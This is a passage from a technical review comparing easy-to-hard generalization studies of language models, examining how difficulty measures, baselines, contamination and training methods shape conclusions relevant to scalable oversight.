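Format could still account for a large part of the SGR, even if it doesn't explain all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 4% of hard GSM8K problems with no examples, 20% with examples that teach only the format, 24% with easy problems and 29% with hard problems. Measured from the zero-shot baseline, the SGR is 20/25, or 80%. Measured from the format-only condition, easy data recover 4/9 of the remaining gap, or 44%. The format-only control was run on MMLU and StrategyQA but not on GSM8K,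 so there are no real numbers for this comparison.

StrategyQA has a similar complication, because the zero-shot model answered "yes" or "no" directly, while the trained model wrote out its reasoning first. Four examples without reasoning raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.9%, and eight examples with reasoning raised it to 72.9%. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the change to written reasoning, which easy examples can demonstrate as well as hard ones. Hase and colleagues considered a zero-shot prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but direct answers worked better.

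### Contamination and other objections

The training data of language models often include benchmark questions, sometimes with their answers, a problem known as contamination. Hase and colleagues found a probable case in one of their comparison models, Qwen 72B, which appears to have been trained on StrategyQA questions with written reasoning. Llama 2 70B and Mixtral gave similar results to each other on this dataset.

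Contamination is a particular problem for a study of elicitation. If a model has memorised the answers to hard questions, easy examples only have to prompt it to give them. The SGR will then be near 100% under any difficulty measure, so agreement between the measures wouldn't reveal the contamination.

Hase and colleagues reply that they wanted to draw out knowledge a model probably has, using supervision that people can easily provide, not to teach it anything absent from its training data. Comparing against hard training data accounts for gaps in the model's knowledge, since a question it can't answer after hard training doesn't count against easy training. They suggest that a future test could use questions about events after the model's training data end, with older material as the easy training set.

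*Paper review* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the experiments make scalable oversight seem easier but questions their implications. Peter Hase, who gave feedback on the draft, replied on contamination that it isn't clear which tasks scalable oversight research should use, or whether it matters if the training data contain information highly relevant to the test. The answer depends on what the supervisor needs. If a model knows the relevant facts but doesn't report them reliably, testing elicitation is appropriate. If the model has to solve problems nobody has solved, relevant facts in the training data are acceptable but memorised answers are not. These benchmarks can't distinguish between the two.

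Another objection is that people have already labelled every question in these datasets, so none of them is beyond human supervision. Hase and colleagues respond that they could not have labelled all the questions themselves. They add that Burns and colleagues, working on a related problem, described generalization from third grade to twelfth grade as a huge leap, while the widest gap Hase and colleagues tested runs from third grade to college. That is a fair defence of the range they tested, but the SGR fell to 57% at this widest gap. Finally, they argue that harder test sets tend to contain more wrong labels, which would make the results less reliable. This is a good reason to begin with questions like those in MMLU, although it leaves the questions that experts often get wrong untested.

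A replication with current models would need harder questions, because a model that already answers nearly all of ARC and GSM8K correctly without examples has almost no supervision gap to recover. Its SGR would be even less stable than the 13B model's. The later study by Kordi and colleagues uses IRT difficulty for all its splits, so it isn't a replication of this study.

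## Transfer tests with difficulty taken from model success rates

Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions from one narrow band of IRT difficulty and tested them on all the others. Accuracy rose mainly on questions of similar difficulty, and training sometimes made a model worse. They conclude that transfer is limited both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. Their conclusion seems to contradict that of Hase and colleagues, but the two studies differ in much more than their difficulty measures.

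### Training on one difficulty bin at a time

The experiments used seven instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. An instruction-tuned (or instruct) model has had extra training in answering requests, whereas a base model such as Llama 2 70B has only been trained to continue text.

For each of the ten bins in a dataset, Kordi and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model, trained all of its weights on that bin for five passes, and tested it on the other nine. The main results come from ARC, BBH, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, MATH and MuSR, which makes 420 training runs across the seven models. They also tried IFEval and GPQA-Extended, but these appear only in an appendix because each bin had fewer than 55 questions and the models showed no clear sign of learning from so few.

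### How to read the heatmaps

Kordi and colleagues present the results for each model and dataset as a grid, with training bins as rows and test bins as columns. Each cell gives the model's accuracy on the test bin after training, minus its zero-shot accuracy on the same questions. If a model solves 30% of bin 7 with no training and 34% after training on bin 2, the cell in row 2, column 7 is +4.

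Cells to the right of the diagonal show easy-to-hard transfer, and cells to the left show hard-to-easy transfer. The diagonal is blank because those cells would test a model on its own training questions.

A grid can be misleading when read only along the rows. Here is an invented example with four bins, in percentage points:

| Trained on | Tested on bin 0 | Tested on bin 3 | Tested on bin 6 | Tested on bin 9 |
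|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 0 | – | +5 | +2 | +1 |
| Bin 3 | +6 | – | +2 | +1 |
| Bin 6 | +6 | +5 | – | +1 |
| Bin 9 | +6 | +5 | +2 | – |

In this example, easy training data are exactly as good as harder data: the hardest questions, in the last column, gain 1 point whichever bin the model trained on. The gain shrinks from 5 points to 1 along the top row because hard questions are difficult to improve on, not because transfer fades.

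Kordi and colleagues cite the decline along a row as evidence that easy-to-hard transfer fails. For scalable oversight, the columns matter more, because they show whether easy training data do worse than hard data on the same hard questions. The real grids don't look like the invented one, however. Training on hard bins often improved accuracy on other hard questions but not on easy ones, which suggests that the match between training and test difficulty matters. The size of the effect in the hardest columns would be the most useful figure, but Kordi and colleagues don't summarise their results that way.

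### Results by dataset

On MMLU-Pro, the 14B Qwen model did well on the neighbouring easy bins after training on bin 0, but its results got worse quickly and were poor from bin 5 upwards. On BBH, training on the hardest bins lowered its accuracy on easy questions below the zero-shot baseline. Kordi and colleagues don't discuss MATH or MuSR separately, but they report that, across the datasets, the largest gains came when training and test difficulty were similar. The gains shrank as the gap grew and could eventually turn into losses.

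Results on ARC barely changed, whichever bins were used for training and testing. Kordi and colleagues count this as a lack of transfer, but the result is little evidence for or against it. If training on a neighbouring bin doesn't help, a more distant bin has no gain to match, and both the numerator and the denominator of the SGR would be close to zero.

On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well between bins, while the Llama models did not improve on most bins. This fits poorly with the claim that the patterns are consistent across models and therefore come from the data. The other results look broadly similar for models from 1B to 14B parameters, and Kordi and colleagues expect them to hold for larger models. But the main model Hase and colleagues tested is five times as large as the largest model here.

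### Three proposed reasons for the disagreement

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated transfer. The first of their three reasons is that human labels don't isolate what is difficult for models, so the easy and hard sets overlap. Such overlap can raise the SGR, as the earlier calculations showed. ARC's grade levels and IRT scores are only weakly related, which would have made it a good test of this explanation. But training on any of the ARC bins produced almost no gain, so the new experiments can't show that a better split would have revealed worse transfer.

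The second reason is that two or three difficulty levels are too coarse. With ten bins, researchers can compare questions that are much further apart in difficulty, which could matter a great deal even with the same measure. In the linear model from the discussion of imprecise splits, an SGR of 40% when the easy and hard sets are the easiest and hardest 30% of problems would fall to about 9% if they were the easiest and hardest 10%. The two studies partly agree on this point, because Hase and colleagues found signs of a decline when they trained on third-grade questions and tested on college ones.

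The third reason is that earlier work covered too narrow a set of skills. This is less convincing as a criticism of Hase and colleagues, who used four datasets, compared with six in the newer study by Kordi and colleagues. Kordi and colleagues say their benchmarks include instruction following, but they left two datasets out of the main results, including IFEval, the one that tests it.

The choice of datasets may still explain part of the disagreement. Both studies use ARC and GSM8K, and their results on these datasets hardly conflict. In the newer study, there were almost no gains to transfer on ARC, and the Qwen models did transfer on GSM8K. The clearest negative results come from MMLU-Pro and BBH, which Hase and colleagues didn't use.

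### Other differences between the two studies

| Feature | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty measure | Seven, mostly human labels and text-based measures | IRT difficulty |
| Difficulty levels | Two or three | Ten |
| Models | Mainly Llama 2 70B, a base model | Seven instruct models, 1B to 14B |
| Training method | Prompt examples, linear probes, QLoRA | Full fine-tuning |
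| Training questions | 8 or 10 in a prompt, otherwise 160 | About 76 to 1,203 |
| Repetitions | Five random selections | One random seed |
| Baseline | Zero-shot | Zero-shot |
| Comparison with hard training data | Yes, on separate hard test questions | Only through neighbouring bins |

The studies also define success differently. Hase and colleagues ask whether easy data help on hard questions about as much as hard data do, while Kordi and colleagues ask whether training on one bin improves accuracy consistently across the whole difficulty range. The positive and negative conclusions can both be true of the same model, because if no training data improve accuracy on hard questions, easy data are as good as hard data and also fail to transfer.

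Both studies use a zero-shot baseline, but it means something different for an instruct model. Suppose a base model solves 5% of hard problems with no examples, 24% after training on easy problems and 29% after training on hard ones. Training on easy problems gains 19 of the 24 points gained by training on hard ones, for an SGR of 79%. Now suppose an instruct version of the model solves 26% with no examples and the same 24% or 29% after training. Training on easy problems now appears as a loss of 2 points, although the trained instruct models solve as many hard problems as the trained base models.

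These numbers are invented, but the first set is close to what Hase and colleagues found on GSM8K. If those gains came from elicitation, instruction tuning probably already elicits much of the same ability, which leaves less for easy examples to add. Some of the negative results could therefore come from using instruct models.

The training method could also contribute to the disagreement, since full fine-tuning, unlike prompting, can damage abilities the model already had. Neither group ran its own training procedure on the other's splits, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement is due to the difficulty measure.

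### Small bins and a single training run

The number of questions per bin varies widely between datasets. The table gives an approximate 95% margin of error for one heatmap cell, assuming that the model's answer switches between right and wrong on a fifth of the test questions after training. The update counts are based on the reported batch size of eight.

| Dataset | Questions per bin | Weight updates | Margin of error |
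|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 76 | 50 | ±10 points |
| ARC | 117 | 75 | ±8 points |
| GSM8K | 132 | 85 | ±8 points |
| MATH | 132 | 85 | ±8 points |
| BBH | 525 | 330 | ±4 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,203 | 755 | ±3 points |

A change of 5 points in one MuSR or ARC cell means very little. The margins also leave out random variation between training runs, since each model was trained only once per bin. MuSR's bins are not much larger than those of the two datasets that Kordi and colleagues excluded as too small.

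Chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, though. An unlucky training run would lower a whole row, and an unusually high zero-shot score would lower a whole column, but neither would concentrate gains along the diagonal. The pattern is also easy to see in MMLU-Pro, the most precise dataset.

### Difficulty and type of question

Neighbouring bins may be similar in more than difficulty. Some tasks in BBH, for example, are harder for models than others. If one task falls mostly into bins 7 to 9, a model trained on bin 8 learns that task and improves on bins 7 and 9, but it learns little about the tasks in bin 0.

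The form of the answer could have the same effect. BBH's logical expressions require the answer "True" or "False", while other tasks require the letter of an option. A model trained on a bin full of lettered-option questions might get worse at the true-or-false ones. This could explain the losses that Kordi and colleagues found on easy BBH questions after training on hard ones, even if difficulty itself had no effect. MMLU-Pro has a similar problem if some subjects are concentrated in particular bins.

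Sorting questions into bins within each task or subject would rule out this explanation. If the gains still clustered near the diagonal, difficulty would be the more likely cause.

### Solution style and answer length

Kordi and colleagues first trained the models on MATH's own solutions or final answers, but every model's accuracy fell well below its zero-shot baseline. They then replaced the originals with correct solutions from Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, which made at least 16 attempts at each problem. For problems that needed more help, the prompts included worked examples, and the models made 32 attempts at a time. Each model trained on the solutions from its own family, Qwen or Llama.

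This replacement was sensible, but it shows that the style of the training solutions can lower accuracy by itself. Kordi and colleagues describe such a replacement only for MATH. The Llama models might have failed to improve on GSM8K because its human-written solutions suited them badly.

The repair could also have made the MATH bins differ in style. Both models may have failed every attempt at some hard problems. If those problems kept their original human-written solutions, the hard bins would contain more of the text that had lowered accuracy. Comparing easy and hard training bins would then partly mean comparing model-written and human-written solutions.

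Kordi and colleagues limited each answer to 256 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words of ordinary English, which adds another complication. A model that works through a problem at length may run out of tokens before it gives the final answer. This would lower its zero-shot score, and training on short solutions would raise the score again even if the model had learned no mathematics.

GSM8K solutions are short at every difficulty level, so training on any bin could shorten a model's answers. This might partly explain the moderate transfer in the Qwen models. But the Llama models had the same length limit and mostly didn't improve, so brevity can explain the difference only if their answers were already short. Counting the answers that reached the limit before and after training would settle this.

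### Training on test questions

IRT scores exist only for questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which mostly come from the benchmarks' test sets. Kordi and colleagues therefore took both their training and their test questions from those sets. The bins don't overlap, so no question is used for both training and testing in the same comparison. But the bins are small because the more than 7,000 problems in GSM8K's training set have no leaderboard results and couldn't be used.

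Contamination could also reduce the gains, because it raises zero-shot accuracy and leaves less room for further training to improve it. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They expect contamination to affect comparisons between bins less than raw accuracy, but it may not be equal across bins.

Faulty questions in the hardest bin are a smaller concern. Training on wrong reference answers could do harm, but Kordi and colleagues found only five in GSM8K's hardest bin, too few to explain why the Llama models mostly failed to improve on that dataset.

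A different kind of selection is harder to rule out. Many of the leaderboard's models have already been fine-tuned, so the questions most of them got wrong will tend to be ones on which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't help. This would make the gains in the last column small, whichever bin the training data comes from.

### Easy2Hard-Bench

An earlier study also took difficulty from the results of solvers, but some of those solvers were people. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, assigned a difficulty score between 0 and 1 to every problem in six datasets. Three of these are new collections with records of human performance:

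- **E2H-AMC** has 3,975 problems from American high school mathematics contests. The organisers publish results from which Ding and colleagues obtained the share of contestants who solved each problem, and an IRT model turned these shares into difficulty scores.
- **E2H-Codeforces** has 7,663 competitive programming problems.
- **E2H-Lichess** has 76,763 chess puzzles from an online chess site.

For programming and chess, the scores come from Glicko-2, a rating system for players. It treats each attempt as a game between a person and a problem. A problem's rating rises when someone fails to solve it, and rises more if that person has a high rating.

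In two published examples, the contest score is 0.13 for a problem about two people frosting cupcakes and 0.78 for one about the number of distinct integers in a 16 × 16 table. The scores depend partly on contestants' results and partly on the AoPS difficulty ratings of the contests. Ding and colleagues used those ratings to put all the problems on one scale, because different contests attract students of different ability.

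The other three datasets are GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande, a test of common sense. For these, Ding and colleagues took models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and searched for a subset whose average accuracy ranked the questions as closely as possible to human judgements. Their measure therefore comes from models but was adjusted to match human opinion, whereas Kordi and colleagues kept every model. Ding and colleagues also preferred a different formula, a Rasch model with an allowance for guessing.

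To check the scores, Ding and colleagues asked 50 students which of two questions was harder, with five students judging each pair. The majority agreed with the scores on 94% of the GSM8K pairs, 74% of the ARC pairs and 73% of the Winogrande pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower, because the survey used only pairs of questions on which the models' average accuracy differed by more than 10 points, and the analysis dropped pairs with very uncertain scores. If the same judgements guided the choice of models, the check isn't independent. The students didn't have to solve the questions, so the survey measured only their impressions of difficulty.

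### Transfer in Easy2Hard-Bench

Ding and colleagues tested transfer on the contest problems, GSM8K and the chess puzzles. They divided the training data into seven difficulty bins and fine-tuned a model on each. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, for the two mathematics datasets and a much smaller GPT-2 model, already trained on records of real games, for chess.

They compared each model with one trained on the same number of problems of random difficulty. Kordi and colleagues didn't train any models on mixed difficulty. If fine-tuning changes the length or style of a model's answers in the same way at every difficulty level, the effect largely cancels out in this comparison. But a score below zero here shows only that training on the bin worked less well than training on a mixture. The model may still have improved on its performance before training.

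The best results again lay along the diagonal, which Ding and colleagues call a "generalization ridge". The ridge was wider for chess, so training helped over a larger range of difficulty. On both mathematics datasets, models trained on harder problems transferred much worse than the model trained on a mixture.

On GSM8K, the advantage of matching training and test difficulty shrank as the training problems became harder. Ding and colleagues consider this consistent with Hase and colleagues' findings. If hard training problems give little extra benefit even on hard test problems, easy data can be almost as effective without transferring very well.

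For the contests and chess, difficulty comes mainly from how people performed, and training still helped most on problems about as hard as the training problems. The diagonal pattern is therefore not limited to scores based on model success. It may still reflect the type of problem, because the contests differ in topic as well as difficulty, and easy chess puzzles may call for different skills from hard ones.

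The evidence is also preliminary. Each comparison had only one random-difficulty model, and the smooth contours in the published plots are interpolated from seven trained models. A ridge provides little evidence about the SGR, because the mixed training set includes hard problems with correct labels, which a supervisor who can label only easy problems would lack.

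## Training studies that rest on one measure or exchange one for another

Most easy-to-hard studies define difficulty in only one way. Some conclude that easy data are almost enough and others that harder data are clearly better, but these studies also differ in task, training method and what they compare. A few experiments change the difficulty measure while keeping the model and training method fixed. Most of these test the order in which a model sees its training problems, so they give only indirect evidence about transfer.

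### Competition levels and reward models

Two older results made easy data look insufficient. Swayamdipta and colleagues found in 2020 that BERT, an early language model, did poorly on common-sense questions after training only on easy ones. The other is Fu and colleagues' finding that prompt examples with more reasoning steps work better. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, cite both as reasons to do more than train a solver on easy problems. (This is a separate paper from the 2026 study of benchmark difficulty by Sun, Yu and colleagues.)

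One study trains a reward model, which scores solutions, on easy problems and uses it to judge solutions to hard ones, on the idea that judging a solution is easier than producing one. It measures difficulty by MATH's competition levels, with levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. The easy problems come with solutions, but the hard ones are only questions.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned solvers directly. They used Llemma, a language model specialised in mathematics, and two sets of model-written solutions. These are the accuracies on MATH-500 with one answer per problem:

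| Model and solutions | Trained on all levels | Trained on levels 1–3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B, PRM800K | 20.6% | 19.8% | 0.8 points |
| Llemma 34B, PRM800K | 25.6% | 24.8% | 0.8 points |
| Llemma 7B, MetaMATH | 31.4% | 30.0% | 1.4 points |
| Llemma 34B, MetaMATH | 35.4% | 32.2% | 3.2 points |

The largest difference is 16 problems out of 500, or 3.2 points. If the two models differ on a fifth of the problems, chance could produce a difference of up to about 4 points. But the test covers all five levels, which could hide a larger loss on the hard ones. Levels 4 and 5 make up about 55% of MATH, so a loss that fell entirely on them would be about 6 points. Some of the loss may come from having less training data, because levels 1 to 3 contain less than half of the problems.

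Sun and colleagues suggest that the PRM800K solutions, which are of lower quality, may teach only the format of the task. The small differences for PRM800K therefore don't show that easy problems taught the model much mathematics.

The reward models did better. A 34B solver reached 52.5% accuracy on MATH-500 when a reward model trained on levels 1 to 3 helped choose the answer from up to 1,024 solutions per problem. With simple majority voting over 256 solutions, a 34B solver trained on easy problems reached at most 46.0%. These two figures use different numbers of solutions, but Sun and colleagues also found that using the reward model beat majority voting when the numbers were equal, especially on levels 4 and 5.

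They also used reward models in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that earns high rewards. A 7B model trained this way reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for the better of the two 7B solvers fine-tuned on all levels. Because easy supervision sometimes beat full supervision, they did not report a measure like the SGR.

So labels on easy problems can be more useful for training a reward model than for training a solver. However, this evidence measures difficulty by competition level, which only roughly predicts how hard a problem is for a model. The reward model may help mostly with the level 4 and 5 problems that models find fairly easy. Grouping the level 4 and 5 problems by pass rate would show whether it does.

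### Reinforcement learning on easy and hard problems

Some studies use puzzles whose difficulty the designer controls. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) measures difficulty by the number of steps in a plan, trains models on short plans, and tests them on longer ones. Every training method except plain fine-tuning improved performance on the longer plans. The best was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens the better ones. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a 3B model trained on Rubik's Cubes up to three rotations from solved could also solve some that were four or five rotations away.

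The positive results come from puzzles like these, where the choice of difficulty measure matters least. A harder puzzle is mostly a longer version of an easy one. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found that, before any training, models' accuracy on deductive puzzles generally fell as the built-in difficulty rose. Step count and model success therefore seem to agree much better on puzzles than on Level 5 MATH problems, where their correlation was close to zero.

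When difficulty was measured by model success, training on harder data sometimes gave better results. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) divided tasks for AI agents into an easy and a hard half by how often a 7B Qwen2.5 model succeeded in eight attempts. In AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, a 3B model did 8.7 points better after training on the hard half than after training on the easy half. In BabyAI, another simulated environment, easy training was 1.3 points better than hard training, since training on the easy half and then the hard half beat easy training alone by 2.0 points and hard training alone by 3.3. The size and direction of the effect therefore differed between the two environments even though difficulty was measured the same way.

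*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained an 8B model on 3,036 programming problems from one difficulty level at a time. Models trained on medium problems did best on both medium and hard test problems. Those trained on hard problems learned slowly and did worse on the programming test, because they rarely received a reward.

This is a general feature of methods like GRPO. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, eight independent attempts will all fail about 85% of the time, leaving no better attempt to learn from. If it solves a problem 98% of the time, all eight attempts usually succeed, and again none is better than the others. The model's success rate on a problem therefore affects how much it can learn from that problem as well as whether researchers call it hard, while school grade has no such direct connection to the training method.

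### Measure and training method vary together

| Study | Difficulty measure | Training | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Seven, mostly human labels and text-based measures | Prompts, linear probes, QLoRA | Easy data with hard data | Easy data usually recovered 70–100% of the gap |
| Kordi and colleagues | IRT difficulty | Full fine-tuning | Each bin with no training | Gains mainly at similar difficulty |
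| Sun and colleagues | Competition level | Fine-tuning of solvers | Levels 1–3 with all levels | Easy data 0.8–3.2 points worse |
| Sun and colleagues | Competition level | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Easy labels with fine-tuning on all levels | Easy labels 2.6 points better |
| *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* | Number of planning steps | GRPO and other methods | Short plans with no training | Gains on longer plans, except with plain fine-tuning |
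| *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* | Success rate of one model | Reinforcement learning | Easy half with hard half | Hard half 8.7 points better in AlfWorld |

No two studies in the table differ only in their measure. The AlfWorld study measured difficulty by model success and compared easy data with hard data, and its result favours hard data. The planning study measured difficulty by step count and compared easy data with no training, and its result favours easy data. Both results could hold for the same problems, so they don't show that model success detects a weakness in easy data that step count misses.

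The two rows for Sun and colleagues even point in opposite directions, although the measure is the same.

### Sorting the same training data by different measures

Curriculum learning presents training problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. An experiment can sort one dataset by several difficulty measures and train a separate copy of the model on each ordering, so that only the order changes. The results can show that two measures are not interchangeable for organising training. But every copy trains on the hard problems and their answers, so the experiment can't show how well a model would do if nobody could label those problems.

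Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, ran the broadest experiment of this kind. They fine-tuned three base models, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 20,000 mathematics problems and tested each on 512 problems from each of five benchmarks. Their measures fall into five families:

- **Problem difficulty** covers the number of reasoning steps, the complexity of the notation, how hard the problem is to understand, and the model's own pass rate. A 72B Qwen model supplied the first three.
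- **Model surprisal** is perplexity, or how unexpected the text of a solution is to the model.
- **Confidence margin** is the gap between the model's first and second choices for the next token.
- **Predictive uncertainty** is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens.
- **Decision variability** is p × (1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is highest for problems the model solves half the time.

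The figures below are GSM8K accuracy after easy-first training minus accuracy after hard-first training, in percentage points, so a positive number means starting with easy problems was better. For the last four measures, "easy" means low perplexity, high confidence or low entropy.

| Measure | Gemma 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | −1.8 | −5.9 | −10.6 |
| Notation complexity | +2.3 | −3.9 | +0.1 |
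| Difficulty of understanding | −1.8 | −4.5 | −5.6 |
| Perplexity of the whole solution | +4.7 | −5.3 | +5.3 |
| Confidence margin | +3.5 | −0.2 | −3.1 |
| Entropy of the whole solution | +0.4 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Entropy per token | +2.1 | −0.6 | +13.3 |

For Llama, hard-first order is much better when the data is sorted by reasoning steps, but easy-first order is much better when it is sorted by entropy per token. Jia and colleagues conclude that no curriculum is best everywhere and that the better direction depends on the model, the task and the measure.

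Many of the differences are too small to interpret. With 512 test problems, chance could again produce a difference of about 4 points, and Jia and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. Their second experiment helps separate stable effects from noise. They divided the data into thirds by each measure, shuffled the problems within each third, and trained on the thirds in order. Llama's 13.3-point difference for entropy per token shrank to 1.0, while its difference for reasoning steps was still −5.7. The effect of step count is therefore more believable than the larger effect of entropy.

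The table omits pass rate because it is unclear which direction counts as easy-first. For confidence margin, the "forward" order starts with the problems on which the model is least confident, so "forward" seems to mean ascending values. If this also applies to pass rate, the forward order starts with the problems the model fails most. Mistral's forward results for pass rate and decision variability are also identical to two decimal places on all five benchmarks. The two measures would give the same order only if Mistral never solved a problem more than half the time, so the match may be a copying error.

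In a further experiment that comes closer to a transfer test, Jia and colleagues trained Llama on only the lowest, middle or highest third of the data by each of five measures, then tested every version on the same benchmarks. On the two harder benchmarks, MATH and MathBench, the lowest third worked best when entropy defined the thirds. For the other four measures, the best results came mostly from the middle third, and the middle-to-high range worked better on harder benchmarks. A researcher who used only entropy might therefore recommend easy training data for hard tests, while one who used perplexity would recommend medium or hard data.

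This is direct evidence that the measure can change a conclusion about which data to train on. The experiment covers only one model, and a high value doesn't always mean a hard problem, since a high confidence margin marks an easy one. The paper also recommends high-uncertainty data for harder tasks, which conflicts with its entropy result. The test benchmarks stay the same whatever the measure, so the experiment shows the effect of using a measure to select training data, but not of also using it to select the hard test problems.

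### Step count against success rate

In *Ladders of Thought*, Liu, Magelinski and colleagues (2026) compared two difficulty measures directly. They trained small models on GSM8K problems and easier versions of them. For example, a problem might say that someone buys three pens at $2 each and two books at $5 each, and ask for the total. An easier version would say that the pens cost $6 altogether, which removes one step. Further rewriting eventually puts the answer in the question, leaving zero steps. GPT-5-mini produced the new versions, solutions and step counts, turning 7,373 problems into 32,566.

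Liu and colleagues sorted the problems into five buckets by step count, from zero to four or more. During training, an automatic scheduler favoured the buckets on which the model was improving fastest. For the alternative curriculum, they sorted the problems into five buckets by Qwen2.5 7B's success rate on each problem instead. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with each curriculum and tested it on GSM8K and four other sets of arithmetic word problems. The table shows the percentage of problems that the model solved at least once in five attempts. The first column of results is for training on the original problems only.

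| Test | Original problems | Step-count curriculum | Success-rate curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.8 | 74.6 | 63.7 |
| ASDiv | 77.7 | 74.9 | 57.8 |
| AddSub | 50.5 | 70.6 | 64.2 |
| MultiArith | 98.3 | 98.9 | 59.4 |
| SVAMP | 60.5 | 71.6 | 46.5 |

The step-count curriculum did better on every test, and only the difference on AddSub could be due to chance in the choice of test problems. Yet problems with more steps had lower success rates for all three models Liu and colleagues checked. Their explanation is that success rate mixes the structure of a problem with superficial features of its text, while step count directly reflects how much reasoning it requires.

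The correlation may be weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues plotted only averages for each step count and gave no correlation coefficient. Rewriting the problems also creates some of the agreement, since a problem that states its own answer takes no steps to solve and is easy for almost any model.

There are also reasons to doubt that the measure alone caused such a large difference. On four of the five tests, the success-rate curriculum did worse than training on the original problems without a curriculum. A loss of 39 points on simple arithmetic suggests the training run went badly wrong. The reported uncertainties cover only the choice of test problems, so they don't measure how much a second run would differ. Other changes to the procedure had even larger effects. When a 14B Qwen model did the rewriting and GPT-5-mini still wrote the solutions, the score on GSM8K fell from 74.6% to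 19.9%.

The buckets also differed in size. The easiest success-rate bucket held 41% of the problems and the hardest held 11%, while the step-count buckets each held between 16% and 23%. The scheduler chooses a bucket before it chooses problems, so if it used all buckets equally often, a problem in the smallest success-rate bucket would appear almost four times as often as one in the largest. For step count, the ratio would be about 1.5. Dividing the problems into five equal groups by success rate would remove the difference between the success-rate buckets.

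The success-rate buckets contain 33,205 problems, which is exactly the 32,566 training problems plus the 639 validation problems. The published table may just count both sets. But if the model trained on the validation problems, the scheduler measured progress partly on problems the model had already seen.

The two curriculum studies also report conflicting results for step count. Jia and colleagues found that starting with many-step problems gave better GSM8K results for all three models, though the difference for Gemma is small. Liu and colleagues found the opposite with OPT-1.3B, an older and smaller model. It scored 29.0% on GSM8K with easy-first training and 21.4% with hard-first training, and its averages over the five tests were 40.9% and 20.3%, respectively. One likely reason is that their hard-first training ended with problems whose answers were already in the question, which may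 have made the model less likely to reason through a problem. The same type of measure can therefore lead to opposite advice when the easiest problems differ.

### Length, vocabulary and loss

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching According to Talents! Instruction Tuning LLMs with Competence-Aware Curriculum Learning*, trained LLaMA 7B on a mixture of mathematics, programming and general conversation. They tested four difficulty measures separately, each time putting the easiest examples first. Two of the measures, total length and variety of vocabulary, come from the text. The other two depend on the model being trained. One is its loss on the correct response, and the other is the output of a separate scoring model trained to recognise which examples the LLaMA model had already learned.

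| Order | GSM8K | HumanEval (programming) | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.0% | 14.6% | 5.63 |
| Length | 33.4% | 14.6% | 5.74 |
| Vocabulary | 33.4% | 15.9% | 5.73 |
| Loss | 34.7% | 14.0% | 5.69 |
| Scoring model | 35.5% | 15.9% | 5.91 |

Li and colleagues write that sorting by length harmed performance on both GSM8K and HumanEval, but the HumanEval score is unchanged. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and every difference in that column amounts to three problems or fewer. On GSM8K, the loss from sorting by length is about 22 problems, which could also be chance. The main results are averages of three runs, but Li and colleagues report no spread for this comparison.

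The scoring model has the best or joint best result on all three tests, which gives some support to measures that follow the model's progress. Length is also an odd measure for such a mixture, because a short mathematics problem may need more reasoning than a long conversation, and sorting by length partly sorts the data by subject.

The same problem affects an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained on one third of the data at a time. They combined all four measures into one adaptive curriculum and called its early, middle and late thirds easy, medium and hard. GSM8K accuracy was 32.3% after training on the easy third and 34.3% after training on the hard third, while the MT-Bench score was 5.89 after the easy third and 5.76 after the hard third. But the early part of the curriculum had relatively more programming, and the later part had more mathematics and conversation. A model trained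 on more mathematics should do better on GSM8K even if difficulty makes no difference, so the GSM8K result does not establish that hard data are better for mathematics.

### Pass rate and labelled difficulty in distillation

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) considers two difficulty measures together in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes its own solutions and a stronger teacher model gives it feedback on them. The researchers examined how often the teacher solved each problem and also varied the difficulty of the training data. They used GSM8K as the easy extreme and DeepMath problems rated above 8 on that dataset's 1-to-9 difficulty scale as the hard extreme.

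They conclude that neither the teacher's pass rate nor the problem's difficulty alone determines whether a training problem is useful. Models trained on either extreme generally did worse than models trained on a varied mixture. The two extremes come from different datasets, so they differ in subject and style as well as difficulty. In this kind of training, the teacher can give feedback on solutions even to problems it usually gets wrong, which may be why its pass rate matters less than a model's own pass rate does in GRPO.

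## How to test a transfer conclusion against every measure

A researcher has to decide which difficulty measure fits the question before checking whether a conclusion about transfer holds under other measures. Asking whether people could supervise a model requires knowing which problems people can label, while asking what a model learns from easy training data requires knowing which problems are easy for models. Four analyses can then show how much a result depends on the choice of measure.

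### Matching the measure to the question

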